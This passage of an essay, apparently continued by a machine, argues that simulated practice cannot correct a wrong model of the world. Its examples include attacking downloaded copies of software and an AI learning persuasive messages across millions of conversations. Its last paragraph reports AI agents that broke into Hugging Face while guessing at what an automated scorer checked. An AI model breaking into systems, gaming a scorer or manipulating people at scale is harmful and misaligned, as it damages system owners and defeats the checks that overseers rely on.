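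The second reader has the stronger argument, because practice in a simulator can't get around the data processing inequality. Practice only works out the consequences of what the programmers put in. A billion practice games can teach a program to win at Stratego because the programmers can give it the real rules. But if they give it a mistaken theory of how voters decide or how a virus spreads, it will learn strategies for a world that doesn't exist. More practice won't reveal the mistake, and the program's strategies may even come to depend on it. Only outside observations can correct the simulator, and in biology researchers often have to wait for cells to grow to get them. In national politics, there is only one history to observe, and nobody can rerun it.

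Some parts of the world are closer to Stratego. An attacker who wants to break into a computer system can often download the same software, run it on a private machine and attack it as many times as necessary. The copy follows the same rules as the target and can be reset at will. Persuasion is somewhere in between. Each conversation takes minutes, but an AI that talks to millions of people could quickly learn which messages work, though it couldn't repeat a first conversation with the same person.

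Even a computer attack can depend on a fact that no copy of the AI has. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were wrong about what the automated scorer checked. They couldn't see OpenAI's version of the scorer, and discussing it among themselves didn't reveal its contents.
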